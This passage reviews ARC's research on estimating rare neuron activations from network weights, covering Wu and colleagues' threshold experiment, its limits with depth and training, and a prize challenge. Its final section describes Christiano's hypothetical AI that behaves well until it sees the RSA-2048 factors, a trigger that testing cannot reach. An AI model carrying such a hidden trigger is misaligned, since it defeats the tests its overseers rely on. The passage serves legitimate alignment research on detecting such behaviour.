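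Wu and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the problem of a unit that is almost always off. They replaced the last ReLU of a network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, then used a new method to estimate how often the output would be 1. With the same amount of computation, sampling could test about 5,700 inputs, and it is worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below one in 5,700. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller than that.

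This is the best evidence so far that researchers can estimate the activity of a rarely active unit from the weights. However, the networks were random and had only a few layers. For estimates of average output, the method's advantage over sampling shrank from a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

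ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that training causes a more serious problem. In a random network, the complicated dependencies between neurons are usually small enough to ignore. Training can make specific ones important, and the method would need to be told which ones to track. ARC says that doing as well as sampling on the 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo* would be a major breakthrough, so the method is still far from working on language models.

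AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* (2026) describes an open contest to predict the average activation of every hidden neuron in a random ReLU network from its weights, using limited computation. The later rounds have a total prize pool of at least $100,000, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). A ReLU neuron's average activation is zero only if the neuron is off on practically every input, so a sufficiently precise method could also find dead neurons without a dataset.

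#### When the probability is not enough

Matolcsi wrote his objections before these results, and the results don't answer most of them. He doubts, for example, that anyone could estimate how often ChatGPT would end a long reply with a death threat if the prompt were ten random words, because a text could reach that ending in too many unlikely ways.

He also recalls an old example of Christiano's in which the correct estimate would not help. An AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The system can check the factors with one multiplication, but testers can't include them in a test because they don't know them. The chance that the factors appear in any set of prompts testers could construct is practically zero, so an accurate estimate would be too, and training the system to lower it would change almost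 nothing. ARC accepts that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases. An explanation of why the detector stays off could still be useful. If it showed that the system multiplies numbers in its prompt and compares the result with RSA-2048, we would know that the detector was off only because the factors had not appeared.
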